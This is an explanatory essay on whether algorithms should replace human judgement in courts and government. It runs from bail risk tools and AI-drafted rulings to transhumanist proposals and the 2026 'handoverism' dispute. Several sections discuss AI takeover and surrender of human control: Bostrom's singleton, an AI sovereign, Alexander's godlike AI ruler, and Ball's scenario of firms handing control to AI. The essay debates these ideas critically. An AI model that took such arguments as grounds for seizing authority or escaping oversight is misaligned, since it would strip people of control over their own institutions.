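# Should algorithms replace human judgement in courts and government? The futurist case and its critics

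## What it would mean to replace human judgement in institutions

Courts and public agencies decide who waits for trial in jail and who receives a disability benefit, and a person usually makes those decisions or at least signs them. Some writers hold that algorithms should make final decisions in courts or government instead, because human officials are error-prone. This is the replacement view, and many of its supporters come from transhumanism, a movement that favours using technology to overcome human biological and mental limits. A state that adopted the view widely would be an algocracy, a government in which algorithms structure or make public decisions and limit human participation in them. Critics answer that human judgement has a value that better outcomes cannot replace. The two sides often mean different things by "judgement", so it helps to start with what a judge does in one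 ordinary decision.

### A bail hearing

Police arrest a 21-year-old woman for shoplifting. She has one earlier misdemeanour conviction, and she missed a court date last year. A judge has to decide whether she waits for her trial at home or in jail.

The judge first has to establish facts, such as whether the missed court date in the file is really the defendant's and whether she was in hospital that day. The judge must then predict whether she will turn up next time and whether the police will arrest her again before the trial. There is also a rule to interpret. State rules vary, but in US federal courts the government has to show that no condition or combination of conditions could assure the defendant's appearance, according to a court opinion on FindLaw, a legal information site, and somebody must decide what counts as assurance. Even a judge who knew every probability exactly would still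 have to weigh values, because probabilities don't determine how much risk justifies jailing someone the law presumes innocent.

After deciding to detain someone, a federal judge must issue an order with written findings of fact and reasons, and must take responsibility for it by signing it. If a magistrate judge (the junior judge who often handles these hearings) signed the order, a district judge can review the matter afresh.

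Algorithms took on the prediction step first. An algorithm is a set of instructions that turns inputs into an output, and a fixed points table is among the simplest. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool for US pretrial hearings, uses tables that a clerk could work through by hand. The table in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) gives the woman one point for her earlier conviction and two for the recent missed hearing. Those three points convert to a failure-to-appear score of 4 on a scale from 1 to 6. For the risk of a new arrest, she gets two points for being under 23, one for the misdemeanour and one for the missed hearing, which convert to a score of 3 out of 6. If she were 23, that score would be 2. She gets no violence flag.

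Other algorithms are harder to follow by hand. In machine learning, a program fits many candidate formulas to past cases and keeps the one with the smallest prediction error. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk tools in criminal courts, identifies only one real use of advanced machine learning for this purpose, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Most of the tools in service are older statistical scores like the PSA. A language model differs from both because developers train it on large amounts of text to produce text. Unlike a points table, it can summarise a hospital letter, apply a legal test to a set of facts or draft the reasons for an order.

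Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also use notation to show how human and machine predictions differ. They write the machine's prediction as $\hat{Y}_M = f(X)$ and the judge's as $\hat{Y}_H = g(X, U, \varepsilon)$. Here $X$ stands for recorded facts such as age and criminal history, $U$ for relevant facts about the case that nobody entered in the data, such as signs of remorse, and $\varepsilon$ for noise, such as the judge's tiredness. Much of the argument about accuracy depends on whether judges gain more from $U$ than they lose to $\varepsilon$. The decision itself, $D$, is separate from both predictions, because a judge may also weigh deterrence or retribution.

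That gap between prediction and decision is easy to miss when a tool prints a score. Fresno County, California, gives a success rate of 85% for people with a new-arrest score of 2, which means about 15 in 100 do not succeed. The data cannot settle whether that is too many to release, so Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat the choice of a risk threshold as a normative matter. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works*, local officials in places that use the PSA must write a "release conditions matrix", a policy that matches scores to conditions of release. They therefore make part of this choice in advance. If a county made its matrix binding, every case would still be shaped by the value judgements of people who had never met the defendant.

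A binding matrix would, however, take away the judge's discretion, which is the freedom a rule leaves an official to choose between lawful outcomes. It would also leave little point in deliberation, which is exchanging and weighing reasons, alone or with others, before deciding. A judge who reconsiders after the defence lawyer brings up the hospital stay is deliberating. A language model can set out reasons on both sides and reach a conclusion, but philosophers disagree about whether this counts as weighing them.

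Responsibility is the step where it is least clear what replacing humans would mean. In this debate, accountability means an identifiable party's duty to explain a decision, correct it and bear consequences for it. Software can generate an explanation and an engineer can fix a fault, but bearing consequences seems to need a person or an organisation.

### Degrees of delegation

An institution can hand over more or less of this work to an algorithm, and the smallest step is to use it only for advice. The PSA's owners stress that judges keep their discretion, weighing the scores along with everything else and disregarding them if they choose.

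A larger step is to have a program draft rulings for judges to sign. In February 2026 half a dozen civil judges in Los Angeles County began testing Learned Hand, a program that summarises motions and drafts tentative rulings, using samples of each judge's writing as a model for style. Court officials require the judges to review and edit each draft before adopting it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* (2026). Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, worried that a proposed ruling could sway judges who had not yet done their own analysis. A judge outside the pilot feared that even a rejected draft would become the reference point for what followed. These are predictions, not findings from the pilot, and Hochman thinks that drafts by human clerks have the same effect. With machine drafts, judges may also be prone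 to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking.

The American Arbitration Association, which runs private dispute resolution, delegates more of the reasoning. Its "AI arbitrator" reads the documents in a construction dispute, applies the law and drafts a complete award. A human arbitrator then revises the draft, issues the award and is responsible for any mistakes, according to the association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*. Both sides must opt in, but neither sees the AI's draft, so they cannot directly tell how much the human changed.

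A machine's draft involves human judgement only to the extent that the person signing it exercises some, so a judge who signs one unread makes the decision in name only. In Nevada, a litigant sued a state judge for allegedly relying wholly on AI to issue a ruling. A federal court dismissed the suit in August 2026 without determining whether the allegation was true, reasoning that issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function and that judicial immunity therefore applies either way. *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order Is Covered by Judicial Immunity* (2026), law professor Eugene Volokh's report on the decision for Reason, points out that an appeal and disciplinary proceedings remain possible. Discipline is a real possibility at least in California, where an appellate court reprimanded a trial judge in March 2026 for signing an order without checking its citations, according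 to a fellow judge's conference remarks reported in *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026).

In a fuller form of replacement, the machine decides and a person who objects can take the case to a human. The closest public example is a modest scheme for automatic online convictions in England and Wales, created by the Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022. The campaign group Fair Trials (2022), describing the plan while it was still a bill, said it would cover certain minor offences that cannot lead to prison and that defendants would enter their pleas online. No court takes part, but a defendant can always insist on going to one, according to the Solicitors Journal's *Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022*. Legal Futures' *Computer says 'guilty'* quotes the Ministry of Justice denying that this amounts to being "sentenced by a computer or algorithm". The ministry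 is partly right, because the government fixes the penalty for each offence beforehand and the software only looks it up, but a lookup table is also an algorithm, and no official considers the individual case.

The scheme is also an imperfect fit, since the court is more an alternative to the online route than an appeal from it. A bail hearing fits better. A machine could replace the magistrate judge, and the district judge would still review the order afresh.

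The most complete form of replacement is a final machine decision that no human can revise. The nearest thing to a real example comes from private arbitration. In February 2025 a start-up called Fortuna Arbitration launched Arbitrus.ai, which it estimated would cost about a tenth as much as usual arbitration. According to LawNext (2025), a legal technology site, the founders tested the system on 100 hypothetical disputes and reported no invented material in its answers. LawNext also reported the company's claim that the system could fully replace human arbitrators, although the company's plans included human review of the output in the first phase and a procedure for appeals. Evans (2026) concludes in *The Silicon Arbiter* that US courts cannot enforce awards made without human involvement under the current arbitration statute.

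The replacement view holds that machines should make the final decision. Tools that advise or draft while a person keeps the final decision are only decision aids. *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy* uses the distinction usual in this literature, between AI that supplements judges and AI that replaces them. A system that lets people appeal a machine's decision to a human fits both categories, because the machine replaces the judge for everyone who does not appeal, while a person has the last word for everyone who does.

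Supporters of replacing human judgement often argue that the state owes people the best available decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. This better-decision argument does not by itself rule out appeals to a human judge, even if machines are more accurate, because the effect of allowing appeals depends on who appeals. Suppose a machine gets 50 of 1,000 bail decisions wrong, and a human judge would get 100 wrong. If all 1,000 defendants appeal and the judge decides every case afresh, the errors double. Now suppose that only 200 appeal, that these include all 50 of the machine's mistakes, and that the judge errs in one appeal out of ten, whether or not the machine was right. The judge corrects 45 mistakes and spoils 15 sound decisions, which leaves 20 errors instead of 50. The numbers are invented, and real appeals would not pick out the mistakes so neatly, partly because a wrongly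 released defendant has no reason to appeal. But the example shows that a less accurate judge can reduce the errors of a more accurate machine.

### Two courts that decide alike

The comparison so far has been about errors, but many critics think errors are not all that matters. The equal-outcomes thought experiment tests this view. Two courts, one staffed by people and the other run by machines, hear the same bail cases and reach identical decisions. The shoplifter goes home in both or waits in jail in both. If the machine court uses a language model, even the written reasons could match word for word. Has the shoplifter lost anything by going before the machines?

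If an algorithm could replace a human court and produce the same outcomes without anything being lost, then human judgement has only instrumental value, meaning value that comes from its outcomes. If something would still be lost, human judgement has intrinsic value, which is value apart from its outcomes. This test works only if "outcomes" includes side effects. For example, defendants might trust a human court more and so return for trial more often. That would be an instrumental advantage, so the thought experiment has to assume that the algorithm matches it.

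Legitimacy, an institution's moral right to make and enforce decisions, also needs to be distinguished from perceived legitimacy, the public's belief that the institution has that right. Researchers measure perceived legitimacy with surveys and experiments. A machine court that people distrusted might have trouble getting them to obey, which is a concern about outcomes. A critic who thinks the court would have no right to jail anyone, however content the public was, is making a different objection, which would apply even if machine and human courts produced equal outcomes.

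Much of the current criticism applies only to machines that decide worse than people do. Invented citations, biased training data and drafts that sway a judge towards the wrong answer are serious problems and good reasons to keep today's systems away from final decisions, but a supporter of replacement can accept all of these objections and wait for better machines. The complaint that no person listened to the defendant is different, because greater accuracy would not resolve it.

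A machine court that decided every case as today's judges do would also repeat their mistakes. If it jailed the same innocent woman, it would matter who had to explain the mistake to her and put it right. Accountability for wrong decisions is probably the main example of an objection that applies to a machine court that only matches today's judges, but mostly not to an infallible one. The objection that no person hears the case would apply to both.

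Even if something valuable is lost in the machine court, people should not necessarily keep the job of judging. Human judging could have intrinsic value and still do more harm than that value justifies, if real human courts jailed many people whom machines would rightly have released. The amount of harm depends on how the two compare in practice, which is hard to measure because when a judge jails the shoplifter, nobody learns whether she would have come back for her trial.

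## Transhumanist and futurist proposals for rule by machine

People proposed handing government over to machines decades before anyone could test whether machines decide better. Most early proposals were about running an economy, with little about courts. Later transhumanist proposals go much further, and some would put one artificial intelligence above every court and parliament on Earth.

### Planners, engineers and the Venus Project

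James Hughes's *Algorithms and Posthuman Governance* (2018) starts the history with Enlightenment thinkers who hoped that modernising monarchs and bureaucrats would govern by reason. It is an insider's account, as Hughes is a leading figure in transhumanist thought and activism, according to the Philosophical Disquisitions podcast notes. In the 1930s, some American critics of capitalism wanted a technocracy, in which scientists and engineers would plan production and replace both the market and the government.

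Computers became part of these proposals in the 1950s through cybernetics, the study of how machines and organisms regulate themselves by feedback. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature, compares it with a target and switches the heating on or off. Cybernetic planners hoped to steer whole industries in roughly this way. The Soviet planning agency, Gosplan, set up an organisation for automated planning in the 1960s. Salvador Allende's government in Chile built a computer hub to coordinate the economy, with advice from the British cybernetician Stafford Beer, who wanted to replace slow bureaucracy with fast feedback.

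Hughes calls the Soviet project ludicrous in retrospect. Computers were scarce, planners needed years to collect the information for a single plan, and everyone knew that the figures from the factories were useless. A faster computer would have fixed only some of these problems. Bad data can also cause errors in court. If a defendant's file includes someone else's missed hearing, a better formula will still give her the wrong score.

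A deeper objection, from economists of the Austrian school, was that no planner could match the information about supply and demand that market prices bring together. Hughes answers that large firms already plan on a huge scale. Walmart, for example, uses software to forecast demand and reorder stock across more than 11,000 stores. But Walmart buys its goods at market prices and has a clear goal, making money, whereas people disagree about what a government should aim for.

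Jacque Fresco, a self-taught American designer, thought that this disagreement would mostly go away. His Venus Project proposes an economy without money in which computers and sensors track the world's resources and work out what to produce and where to send it. The project says that nobody would make these decisions, because computers would arrive at them from data about resources and technology. Fresco also expected most crime to disappear along with scarcity, which would leave courts with little to do.

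This is more plausible for steel than for justice. If there is enough steel for everyone, nobody has to decide who goes without. But when two separated parents each want their child to live with them, producing more goods won't resolve the dispute, and sensors can't settle which of them should get custody. Somebody still has to decide such cases or write the rule that a computer applies to them.

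### McCarthy's question about judges

The first well-known argument for machine judges came from John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence". Joseph Weizenbaum, who had built the early chatbot ELIZA, reported in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that McCarthy had asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and had answered "nothing". It seemed to follow that building machines to make judicial decisions was a proper aim for AI research.

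The argument works only if a judge's skill consists of knowledge and people can put all of that knowledge into a form a computer can use. Weizenbaum doubted both claims. He thought some of what people know comes from having a human body and from having grown up among people who treated them as human, and that nobody can pass this on in words.

Weizenbaum accepted that computers could make judicial decisions and might even get some of them right. His main objection was that they would reach those decisions on grounds that no human being should be willing to accept, so people ought not to give them the task. He called even asking McCarthy's question an obscenity. He also argued, more modestly, that because nobody yet knew how to make a computer wise, nobody should yet give computers work that demands wisdom.

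McCarthy wrote a very hostile review of the book and stood by his question, provided that "tell" could mean "eventually tell" and the knowledge was something one person could reliably teach another. "Tell" now seems a dated word for how computers acquire knowledge, because language models learn a great deal from text that no programmer set out as rules. This weakens Weizenbaum's doubts about what a computer can know, and perhaps his point about wisdom too, since he tied it to what was possible at the time. His main objection, that a machine decides on unacceptable grounds, is unaffected and applies equally to correct decisions. Anyone who judges a ruling by how persuasive its written reasons are, as Eugene Volokh proposes to do with AI judges, will miss this problem.

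### Istvan's robot president

Zoltan Istvan ran for US president in 2016 as the candidate of the Transhumanist Party. In a column that June, *Wild Transhumanist Campaign Tech We'll See in Future Presidential Elections* (Istvan, 2016), he suggested that superintelligent AI might arrive within 10 to 15 years and asked why the country should not then have a robot president. He wrote that it would be "totally altruistic", with no personal desires and no interest in what lobbyists could offer. For each decision it would calculate the greatest good for the greatest number of people and act on the result.

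Istvan objects to human politicians mainly because they are selfish, and he includes himself. In an interview for Pacific Standard's *Should We Be Excited or Terrified About AI Politicians?* during his campaign, he said he would love an AI to replace him. But he also described a "real-time democracy" in which citizens would vote constantly on their phones, and later through brain implants, and an AI would carry out their instructions. The column describes a similar idea, a fourth branch of government through which people's votes on issues could have legal effect.

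Istvan gives the machine two jobs, obeying voters and calculating the greatest good, but never says which takes priority when they conflict. If 55% of citizens voted to jail everyone accused of shoplifting until trial, and the machine calculated that this would do more harm than good, it would have to either carry out the policy anyway or treat the vote as only advice. Istvan's column combines the two jobs in its last lines, where he hopes that technology will make life more democratic and also that it might make elections disappear altogether.

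The interviewer at Pacific Standard asked how the machine would know which policies to adopt and where its authority would come from. He or she also pointed to Volkswagen, whose engineers had recently been caught hiding code in car engines to cheat emissions tests. Even if a machine has no greed of its own, it can still serve its programmers' greed. James Barrat, who wrote a book about the dangers of AI, expected intelligent machines to end up running power, water and finance, but did not regard this as an improved democracy. He compared it to Plato's ideal city, with machines in place of the philosopher kings.

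The robot president proposal is thin as a political programme, consisting of a few partly playful sentences in a magazine column. It matters as a plain statement of the popular version of the replacement view: human officials are self-interested, a machine need not be, and so a machine should govern.

### Bostrom's singleton

The philosopher Nick Bostrom came to the idea of rule by machine through the study of catastrophic risk. In a 2006 paper, which Hughes quotes, he defined a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency must be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and to control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

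Under this definition, a singleton need not be a machine. Bostrom has said that a world democracy, a dictatorship or a single dominant AI could be one. Each could solve problems that separate states cannot, such as stopping an arms race that every side would rather avoid. A singleton is not necessarily good, since a world tyranny would qualify. Bostrom's main claim in the 2006 paper was a prediction that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton of some kind.

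Hughes presents Bostrom as more committed to the idea of an AI-based singleton, which he says Bostrom has long thought inevitable. The singleton, possibly combined with human institutions, would suppress dangerous AIs and reduce risks such as nuclear war and bioterrorism. Hughes also finds an argument for an "AI sovereign" in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). According to this argument, superintelligence will emerge and come to dominate human affairs. It could be catastrophic if it pursued its own goals, or pursued ours in ways we failed to anticipate, so people should design it with great care to protect human interests.

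Someone can accept every step of that argument and still not want a machine to rule, because its first premise is that a superintelligence will dominate, and its conclusion is only that a benevolent one would be better. The case for an AI sovereign depends on that first premise, so anyone who thinks people could decline to build a superintelligence, or could keep it subordinate, has no reason to accept the conclusion.

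### What people would want if they knew more

A benevolent superintelligence would need a goal, and asking people what they want has drawbacks because they hold false beliefs, disagree with each other and regret their choices. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist prominent among those hoping for such a machine, proposed an alternative in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). "Volition" here means what a person would choose if they understood the choice better, and extrapolating it means predicting it from what the person is like now.

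His simplest example has two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knew this would hand him box B, and would be doing what Fred wants in the sense that matters to him. The full proposal applies the same thought to everyone on Earth and to much harder questions. It can be hard to picture, so imagine a county where most residents want the courts to jail every accused shoplifter until trial. The AI would go through roughly these steps:

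1. It would model what each resident would want with more knowledge. If jail costs people their jobs and leads to more theft later, residents who only wanted less theft would drop the demand.
2. It would let the modelled residents think faster and further, so that they notice, for instance, that they would object to the same treatment for their own children.
3. It would make them more like the people they wish they were. A resident who is vindictive but would rather not be would lose some of the vindictiveness.
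4. It would model how their views would develop if they had grown up further together, arguing with and learning from one another.
5. It would check where the resulting wishes agree. Agreement gives the AI something to act on, while conflict is a reason for it to hold back.
6. It would then act on the shared wishes, also taking into account how people would want it to do the extrapolating.

Hughes quotes a 2007 summary by Kaj Sotala, in which the AI would gradually direct humanity towards a future that fulfils everyone's volition, without instantly changing people into their ideal selves.

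This idea is much more careful than Istvan's. The machine doesn't apply its own theory of the greatest good, and it isn't meant to obey every passing opinion. But it follows the wishes of better-informed versions of the county's residents, and because those versions don't exist, the actual residents cannot confirm that they would release the shoplifter. If the residents protest, they show what they want now, which is already expected to differ from what they would want if they were better informed.

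Hughes finds this sinister. He calls the proposal Silicon Valley's version of the Communist Party working out the true interests of workers too deluded to see them, and quotes Yudkowsky on the "silliness of arguing with your own extrapolated volition". The comparison is partly unfair, since the Party had interests of its own and the proposal tries to design an AI that has none. But in both cases, a citizen who disagrees faces an authority that claims to know her real wishes better than she does.

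In partial defence, Yudkowsky described the procedure as a starting point that could replace itself, so if people on reflection would rather make their own mistakes, the AI should step back and let them. In principle it could leave every human court in place, because people with more knowledge might still want human judges. Coherent extrapolated volition would therefore leave the AI to decide whether people or machines should do the judging, which is not quite the replacement view. The decision would depend on a prediction that nobody could check directly. Yudkowsky later treated the procedure as a goal for when people can reliably give an AI complicated aims, not for the first powerful system they build.

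### Transhumanists who want people in charge

Transhumanism aims to overcome human limits, and in politics there are two ways to do that. One is to hand decisions to something without those limits. The other is to leave people in charge but reduce their limits, with better tools or by changing their minds and bodies. Hughes mostly takes the second approach.

He describes some futurists, libertarians and authoritarians as "half-seriously musing" about replacing democracy with AI. He is much friendlier to automation himself than that phrase suggests. In his view, bureaucracies are already algorithms, since officials apply written rules to forms, and automating one mostly removes the officials and the paper. He thinks algorithms can make administration cheaper, faster and fairer, and that only algorithmic governance can protect people from accelerating technological dangers. He concedes that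 tools meant to reduce judges' biases in bail and parole have not been very successful, because their data reflect a racist society.

Hughes disagrees with the supporters of an AI sovereign about who should have control. He argues that decisions about public policy and resources are political and need debate and a balance of interests. He thinks an AI ruler would probably acquire different interests from the people it governed, as kings and technocrats did. He also takes seriously the writer Tom Smith's worry that a conscious machine would be either our master or our slave. Hughes concludes that the best machinery of government would have no consciousness or will and would serve as a vehicle for democratic decisions.

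Hughes admits that individual citizens are poorly equipped to oversee a highly automated state. He wants to automate much of the oversight too, with algorithms that watch officials on citizens' behalf, inform debate and combine people's views into decisions. He seems to expect a "cyborg citizenry", people whose enhanced abilities would let them keep up, to check those algorithms. Without the enhancement, his plan could come to resemble the kind of government he criticises, in which people formally control a system they cannot follow.

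David Wood, a British futurist, has a more limited plan. One goal of his roadmap for 2035, set out in *Politics and AI* (Wood, 2020), is for parliament to work in close partnership with a "House of AI", a revising chamber that would examine and improve bills written by others. Wood expects AI to find problems in draft laws earlier and to suggest ways of combining older ideas. It could also warn debaters when they are getting tired or bigoted, or are choosing their evidence selectively.

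Whether the House of AI would be a decision aid depends on its powers. Britain's current revising chamber, the House of Lords, can delay most bills but cannot block them for good. An AI chamber with the same powers would leave the final decision with elected members, whereas one with a full veto would share that decision with them. Wood warns that AI systems have serious faults and that people trust them without checking. He also discusses the writer Jamie Bartlett's fear that people who delegate more and more moral decisions will lose the ability to make hard ones.

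This fear is a problem for any plan that keeps humans formally in charge. If legislators who rely on the House of AI get worse at judging bills, their right to overrule it will become less useful each year. A supporter of replacement could say that Wood's arrangement only delays the handover. Wood could reply that a slow loss of skill leaves time to notice and correct it, which seems right, but only if someone is measuring how well legislators judge bills.

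### Forecasts and recommendations

Many people who discuss rule by machine do not advocate it. The best known is the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose *Homo Deus* (2016) described "dataism", the belief that the universe consists of flows of data and that anything's value lies in its contribution to processing them. If people are algorithms too, and a computer processes data better than they do, a dataist will conclude that authority should pass to the computer. Harari thought this belief was spreading, but he offered his scenarios as possibilities rather than predictions and ended the book by asking whether life really is just data processing. His more recent remarks are warnings. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes his fear that within 5, 10 or 20 years people will "have no idea what is happening anymore" in finance, politics or science.

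Elon Musk, quoted in Wisdom of Crowds' *Remainder Humanism*, has forecast that AI, not humans, will be in charge in the long term. Lawyers who expect a "legal singularity", in which machines make the outcome of every legal dispute predictable, are also mostly forecasting.

Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, explains how the forecast could come true. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that gives his own views, he imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than people can, even people assisted by AI. Human managers would then only slow the company down, so its owners would have a strong reason to hand control to the AI. If competition pushed every firm the same way, people would lose control of the economy without anyone having chosen that, and they might then lose political power too. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI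 Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that Ball said many in the AI industry accept this future because they think it inevitable, not because they think it good, and that he urged his audience to reject it.

Ball's mechanism applies less well to courts than to companies, because a firm that keeps slow human managers can go bankrupt, while public courts don't compete for defendants. Private arbitrators do compete for business, so if Ball is right, machines should take over arbitration sooner than public courts.

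Scott Alexander, an influential blogger on AI, goes beyond forecasting in *Against Against Handover*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He rejects the view that AIs should take over at humanity's expense, but finds "handoverism" plausible. This is the view that people should put their own interests first, but that AIs in positions of control may serve those interests well. He argues that the state is a service provider that supplies public order, coordination and redistribution. People will automate rubbish collection if robots do it better, and he argues that they should also automate legislation if robot legislators provide order and coordination better.

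Alexander describes five possible arrangements, from weakest to strongest. The weakest is to build military AIs that are loyal to democracy itself rather than to any officeholder. A would-be tyrant today needs the cooperation of soldiers and workers, many of whom believe in democracy, but once machines replace them, a president who commands the machines could seize power. Alexander admits that even this arrangement hands over something important, since the constitution would ultimately depend on the values of machines.

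His next step is a constitutional amendment that lets an AI run for president. He asks the reader to imagine a candidate that cannot lie, has no wants of its own, consults wiser people where it is weak, and agrees with the reader on policy more than any human rival does, and then asks why the reader would vote for the human. In a third arrangement, each citizen trains an AI on her political views, which negotiates and votes for her as she would if she were smarter and better informed. This arrangement resembles Yudkowsky's proposal, with the large difference that she can override her AI whenever she likes.

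The thought experiment about the candidate is effective, but it assumes away most of what people worry about. A real voter would know only that the AI seemed honest. Alexander expects this reply and calls it fighting the hypothetical. That is fair if the question is whether an ideal machine ruler would be acceptable, but not if it is whether to elect an actual AI.

In the strongest arrangement, which Alexander titles "God", people who are satisfied that a godlike AI is on their side let it arrange the world as it sees fit. Ruxandra Teslo objects to this in *Handing over humanity* (2026). She doubts that anyone could determine whether the AI was on their side, and asks where most of humanity would get to consent. The consent objection has much less force against the AI president, who would have to win an election. Teslo also quotes an employee of a large AI company who expects a benevolent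 AI to rule over people permanently. He said that this was not his preferred outcome, but that he could see no other option once superintelligence exists and it was better than everyone dying.

### The dispute of November 2026

That mixture of resignation and approval became a public dispute later the same month. On 25 November, the news site Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). Citing unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, Mills reported that some employees at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had come to agree that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should, as long as the handover is safe. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has often advocated human control of AI and that the company trains Claude not to undermine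 human oversight.

Mills also collected earlier remarks by Amodei, who told the New York Times in February 2026 that where lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In 2024 Amodei predicted that AI systems would lead scientific research and give orders to humans, and he described a possible economy in which AIs distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward, perhaps based on human values. He told CBS that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their enemies used them first. But he had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

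Amodei answered the same day in a post that NDTV Profit printed in full. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted to "surrender human free will", and said that turning over governance to AI was a terrible idea. He thought the old case against autocracy applied to it word for word. He accused Axios of confusing AI that governs with AI that completes a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He described his view of AI completing such tasks as mixed, because he saw large benefits in many cases but reasons for limits in others, especially where AI builds the next generation of AI. Axios told Newsweek that it stood by the report, according to Castro.

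An AFP report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, said that Amodei did not address his previous remarks. That is mostly true, but he did defend his remark about weapons, noting that Anthropic had refused to let its existing models run autonomous weapons. He did not explain his remark about life-critical cases. That remark is compatible with his denial if he meant cases like driving and medicine.

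Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, and Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer of Meta, both spoke before the Axios report appeared, and neither named Anthropic. Altman said that he wanted people to have agency over the future, and that a cure for cancer in exchange for all control and voice would be "a terrible sales pitch". Wang wrote on 22 November that people should not be okay with a "handover" of society to AI. Nash's *Anthropic CEO Denies Calling For World to ‘Surrender Human Free Will’* quotes more of Wang's warning, including that it was "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" over a vastly smarter superintelligence.

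All three executives publicly rejected a handover, and all three run or help run companies that compete to automate more work. Amodei accused some rival chief executives of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different. The criticism is fair, but it is no reason to believe his assurances more than theirs.

Outside observers disagree about whether to believe Amodei's denial that he supports a handover to AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, wrote in *Being Against Handoverism* that the denial was consistent with Amodei's other public statements, but that no AI company has a workable plan for superintelligence that avoids a handover. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that one can reasonably infer from Amodei's writing, and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders, that he supports a handover.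 Williams also cites an estimate by Teslo that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports one, but Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks, so the estimate is probably very uncertain.

The distinction between governing and completing tasks is hard to apply to a court. A bail decision is a task with a clear beginning and end, like designing a drug, but it is also an act of government, since the state can use it to lock someone up. Amodei wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that he was not suggesting literally replacing judges with AI, though he thought AI's impartiality could do a lot for the law, at least as an aid to human decisions.

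The advocates of rule by machine whom Mills describes often argue by analogy with self-driving cars. They say that people should drive much less, if at all, once statistics show that the cars crash less than human drivers do. To apply the argument to judges, they would have to show that judges make mistakes as drivers do, and that a machine would make fewer.

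## The argument from human error and the evidence for it

The comparison with drivers is one version of an argument from human error, which runs in four steps:

1. Human officials make mistakes and treat similar cases differently.
2. Algorithms make fewer mistakes on the same task.
3. Institutions should use whichever decision maker errs less.
4. Therefore algorithms should make the decisions.

Peluso Lopes (2025), in *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI*, describes a version of the argument that also deals with secrecy. According to this version, a court loses nothing by switching to a machine that nobody can see inside, because nobody can see inside a judge's mind either. Peluso Lopes rejects the argument, partly because a machine's errors can be hard to detect and can affect far more people than one judge's errors.

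For more than seventy years, researchers have tested whether officials err and whether algorithms err less. This evidence can't settle whether institutions should care only about errors, because that is a question about values.

### Bias and noise

A judge whose sentences are too long on average has a bias, while unjustified variation in a judge's sentences for the same crime is called noise. Most judges presumably have some of both, and a standard formula shows how the two combine.

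Imagine that the correct sentence for a particular burglary is 24 months, and that a judge decides the case many times without remembering the earlier decisions. Half the time the judge gives 21 months and half the time 29. The average is 25 months, so the bias is 1 month. Every sentence is 4 months away from that average, so the noise, which statisticians measure as a standard deviation, is 4 months. The formula is:

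$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}^2$$

The judge scores 1 + 16 = 17. Averaging the squared errors directly gives the same answer, since the sentences are either 3 months too short or 5 months too long, and the average of 9 and 25 is 17. A rule that gives 27 months every time has a bias of 3 and no noise, so it scores 9. The rule does much better than the judge, even though its bias is three times as large.

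The formula holds because each error is the sum of two differences, one between the decision and the judge's average, and one between that average and the correct sentence. Squaring the sum gives the square of each difference plus twice their product. The product term disappears when we average over all the decisions, because the differences above and below the judge's average cancel out.

Averaging the decisions of several judges also reduces noise. If three judges like this one each chose a sentence independently and the court used the average, the squared noise would fall from 16 to about 5.3. The panel would score about 6.3, which is better than the rule. Noise in individual judges is therefore not by itself a reason to replace them with a machine, although three judges cost more than one and averaging helps less if they all get tired or angry at the same moments.

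A bigger problem is that the formula requires knowing the correct sentence. I could say 24 months only because I invented the example, and no court can look the number up. Researchers can measure noise without it by giving several judges the same file and comparing their sentences. This method can't measure bias, so there is much better evidence that judges are inconsistent than that they are too harsh or too lenient.

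The formula also makes rules look better than they are if we forget the facts they ignore. Suppose the correct sentence is 22 months for half of all burglars and 32 months for the other half, because of circumstances that nobody enters on the form. A rule that always gives 27 months has no bias on average and treats identical forms identically. But it is wrong by 5 months in every case, so its mean squared error is 25. A judge who noticed those circumstances could be quite noisy and still do better.

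Most of the good evidence about algorithms and officials is about prediction, because it is easier to check whether a released defendant came back to court than whether a sentence was right.

### Clinicians and formulas

The psychologist Paul Meehl started this line of research in 1954 with his book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He wanted to know whether experts or formulas were better at combining information about a person to predict, for example, whether a student would pass a course or a prisoner would break parole. The formula did at least as well as the experts in all but one of about 20 studies that compared them.

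In 2000 William Grove and colleagues published a meta-analysis that pooled 136 comparisons of formulas with experts in psychology and medicine. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33–47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, and the experts did substantially better in 6–16%. Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2006.

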